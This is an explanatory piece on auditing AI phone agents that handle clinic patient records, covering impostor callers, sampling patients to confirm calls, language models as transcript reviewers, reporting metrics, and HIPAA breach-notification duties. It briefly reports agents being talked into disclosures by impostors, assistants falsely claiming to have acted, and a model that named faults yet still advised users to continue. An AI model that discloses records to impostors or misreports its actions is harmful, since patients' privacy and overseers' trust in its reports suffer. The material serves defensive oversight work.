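A patient on dialysis may call every few days, so the number of different callers is more informative than the number of calls. If the agent more often tries to open records before verifying the caller, impostors may have found a persuasive new story, or an update may have gone wrong.

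Even a careful listener may not recognise an impostor who passed every check, but the patient knows whether they made the call. A clinic could message a random sample of patients after disclosures, using the contact details they prefer: "Someone heard information from your record by phone yesterday. If it wasn't you, please call us." Only replies count, because silence doesn't prove that the patient made the call. If 3,000 patients confirm their calls and none denies one, the 3/n rule puts the share of wrongful disclosures below about 0.1%, provided those who replied are typical. The method will miss an impostor who controls the patient's phone, so some of the messages should go to a second contact on file.

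### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read every transcript, which no clinic's staff could do. A study by He and colleagues compared a model's grading of 100 conversations with that of two doctoral students. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa between the model and the students was 0.86 for when the assistant recognised the attack, close to the 0.91 between the two students. For false claims of having acted, the figures were 0.79 and 0.83.

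Models did worse when Xu and colleagues gave them the whole conversation at once instead of turn by turn. The share of scams flagged fell by about 24 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 37 for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the gap arose because the turn-by-turn format gave models up to five chances to raise an alarm. When GPT-4o read full transcripts of 60 genuine housing conversations, it named a fault in every one but still recommended each time that the user continue.

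A model reviewer works best on narrow questions, such as "Did the agent reveal which answer was wrong?" Ordinary code can compare times in the log to determine whether the gate released a field before the caller passed verification. To measure how much the reviewer misses, staff can plant test calls with known mistakes. If the reviewer finds 45 of 50, it probably misses about one in ten mistakes of that kind. The company that runs the reviewer also needs a HIPAA contract.

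### Measures worth reporting

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Wrongful disclosures | Confirmed disclosures to someone without a right to the information, per 10,000 record requests |
| Genuine callers turned away | Share of genuine callers with a record request who got neither the information nor a workable alternative, by group |
| Hints | Share of reviewed failed checks in which the agent revealed that a record existed or which answer was wrong |
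| Early record requests | Times the model tried to open a record before verification, per 10,000 record requests |
| Delay after a failed check | Median time until a genuine caller got the information another way |
| Time to detection | Median time between a wrongful disclosure and someone at the clinic or vendor noticing it |

The rate of wrongful disclosure depends on which calls are counted. Suppose 4,000 of a clinic's 10,000 calls ask for something from a record, and two of those end in wrongful disclosures. The rate is five per 10,000 record requests but only two per 10,000 calls. A vendor could lower the per-call rate without verifying callers any better if its agent answered more calls that don't involve records, such as questions about parking.

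The measured rate of wrongful disclosure will be lower than the true rate because it includes only cases that somebody discovered. The measured rate may rise when a clinic improves its audits. The clinic should report this rate alongside the number of patients it asked and the number who replied.

Patient records usually show age, preferred language and whether the patient has a mobile phone or uses a relay service, so a clinic can compare failure rates across those groups. It can study accents through test calls. One month of data gives only a rough estimate for a small group. If four of 40 relay users fail verification in a month, the rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%. Combining several months gives a better estimate, though the clinic should still investigate all four failures immediately.

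### After a wrongful disclosure

Suppose Anna Reed tells the clinic that she didn't make yesterday's call about her biopsy. The clinic should first prevent further harm by canceling any open permission, blocking phone access to her record, and reversing recent contact changes. It should also save the log and recording before any automatic deletion, and look for other records that the same caller asked about. If the cause was a software fault, the clinic should switch off record lookups for everyone. The agent can still give directions and take messages.

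HIPAA presumes that an impermissible disclosure is a breach unless the clinic or vendor can show a low probability that someone has compromised the information. eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009) lists four factors that this assessment must consider. Here they are for Anna's case and for a milder one, in which the agent confused two patients with the same name:

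| Factor | Anna's ex-husband heard her biopsy result | The other Anna Reed heard a cholesterol result and reported the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Nature and extent of the information | A diagnosis linked to a known person | One figure, linked to a name |
| Who received it | Someone who may use it against her | A patient with no apparent interest in it |
| Whether the person actually acquired it | Yes | Yes |
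| How far the clinic has reduced the risk | It can't make him forget | She has agreed in writing not to share it |

The clinic has to notify Anna. It could argue that the second case carries a low risk, but the burden of proof is on the clinic, and telling the affected patient is the safer choice. If the caller had hung up before hearing anything, the third factor would favour the clinic. To prove that, the clinic would need a record of the audio the system played, because the model may have generated an answer that nobody heard.

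The clinic must notify the patient without unreasonable delay, and within 60 calendar days of discovering the breach. A breach counts as discovered once the clinic would have known about it through reasonable diligence, so failing to check the logs doesn't extend the deadline. The notice must explain in plain language what happened, what kinds of information were involved, how the patient can protect herself, what the clinic is doing and how to contact it. The clinic normally sends the notice by first-class post, or by email if she has agreed. In urgent cases it may also phone her.

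Before sending the patient anything about the breach, staff should check that the impostor hasn't changed her address on file, and follow any instructions she has given about where to contact her. Otherwise, a letter could go to the impostor.

The clinic must also tell HHS. If the breach affects fewer than 500 people, the clinic has until 60 days after the end of the calendar year. If it affects 500 or more, the clinic must report to HHS when it notifies the patients, and if more than 500 of them live in one state, it must also tell prominent local media. An impostor usually targets one person, but a faulty update could repeat the same disclosure on hundreds of calls before anyone noticed.

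The vendor must notify the clinic, also without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. As far as possible, it must name the affected patients and supply the details the clinic needs for its notices. The clinic remains responsible for notifying patients, though the contract can require the vendor to send the letters. If each side used its full 60 days, a patient might wait 120 days for notice. That limit may be shorter when the vendor is legally the clinic's agent, because the clinic's 60 days then start when the vendor discovers the breach. A contract that requires the vendor to report within a day or two avoids most of this uncertainty.

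Under HIPAA, security incidents include attempts at unauthorised access, and the vendor's contract must require the vendor to report any incident it becomes aware of. The vendor should therefore tell the clinic about failed impersonation attempts as well as successful ones. A monthly summary is probably enough for isolated wrong answers, but repeated attempts to get one patient's information need a call to the clinic the same day.

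### Certificates and "HIPAA compliant" labels

A vendor's "HIPAA compliant" label doesn't show that anyone has tested its agent against impostors. HHS's *Are we required to certify our organization's compliance with the standards?* explains that the Security Rule doesn't require certification. A clinic may pay an outside organisation to do its periodic evaluation, but HHS doesn't recognise private certificates and can still find a violation afterwards.

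Vendors also cite SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor assesses a company's controls, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. These can provide useful evidence about who can log in to the vendor's servers and how it approves software changes, but neither requires an auditor to test the agent by posing as an unauthorized caller, such as a patient's ex-husband.

Their value also depends on the auditor. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a company that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for both and sending customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. Delve disputes the claims and says its reports look alike because they use standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed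 certificates may bear the liability.

A clinic can learn more by asking the vendor for specific evidence:

- how many impostor calls it ran, of what kinds, and how many ended in disclosure
- how many matched genuine callers the agent turned away, by group
- which versions of the model, instructions and gate it tested
- whether the clinic may run its own test calls and export its own logs
- how quickly the vendor will report a wrongful disclosure or a change of model

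If the vendor has no figures for impostor calls, the clinic can make those calls itself on a trial system before connecting the agent to real records.
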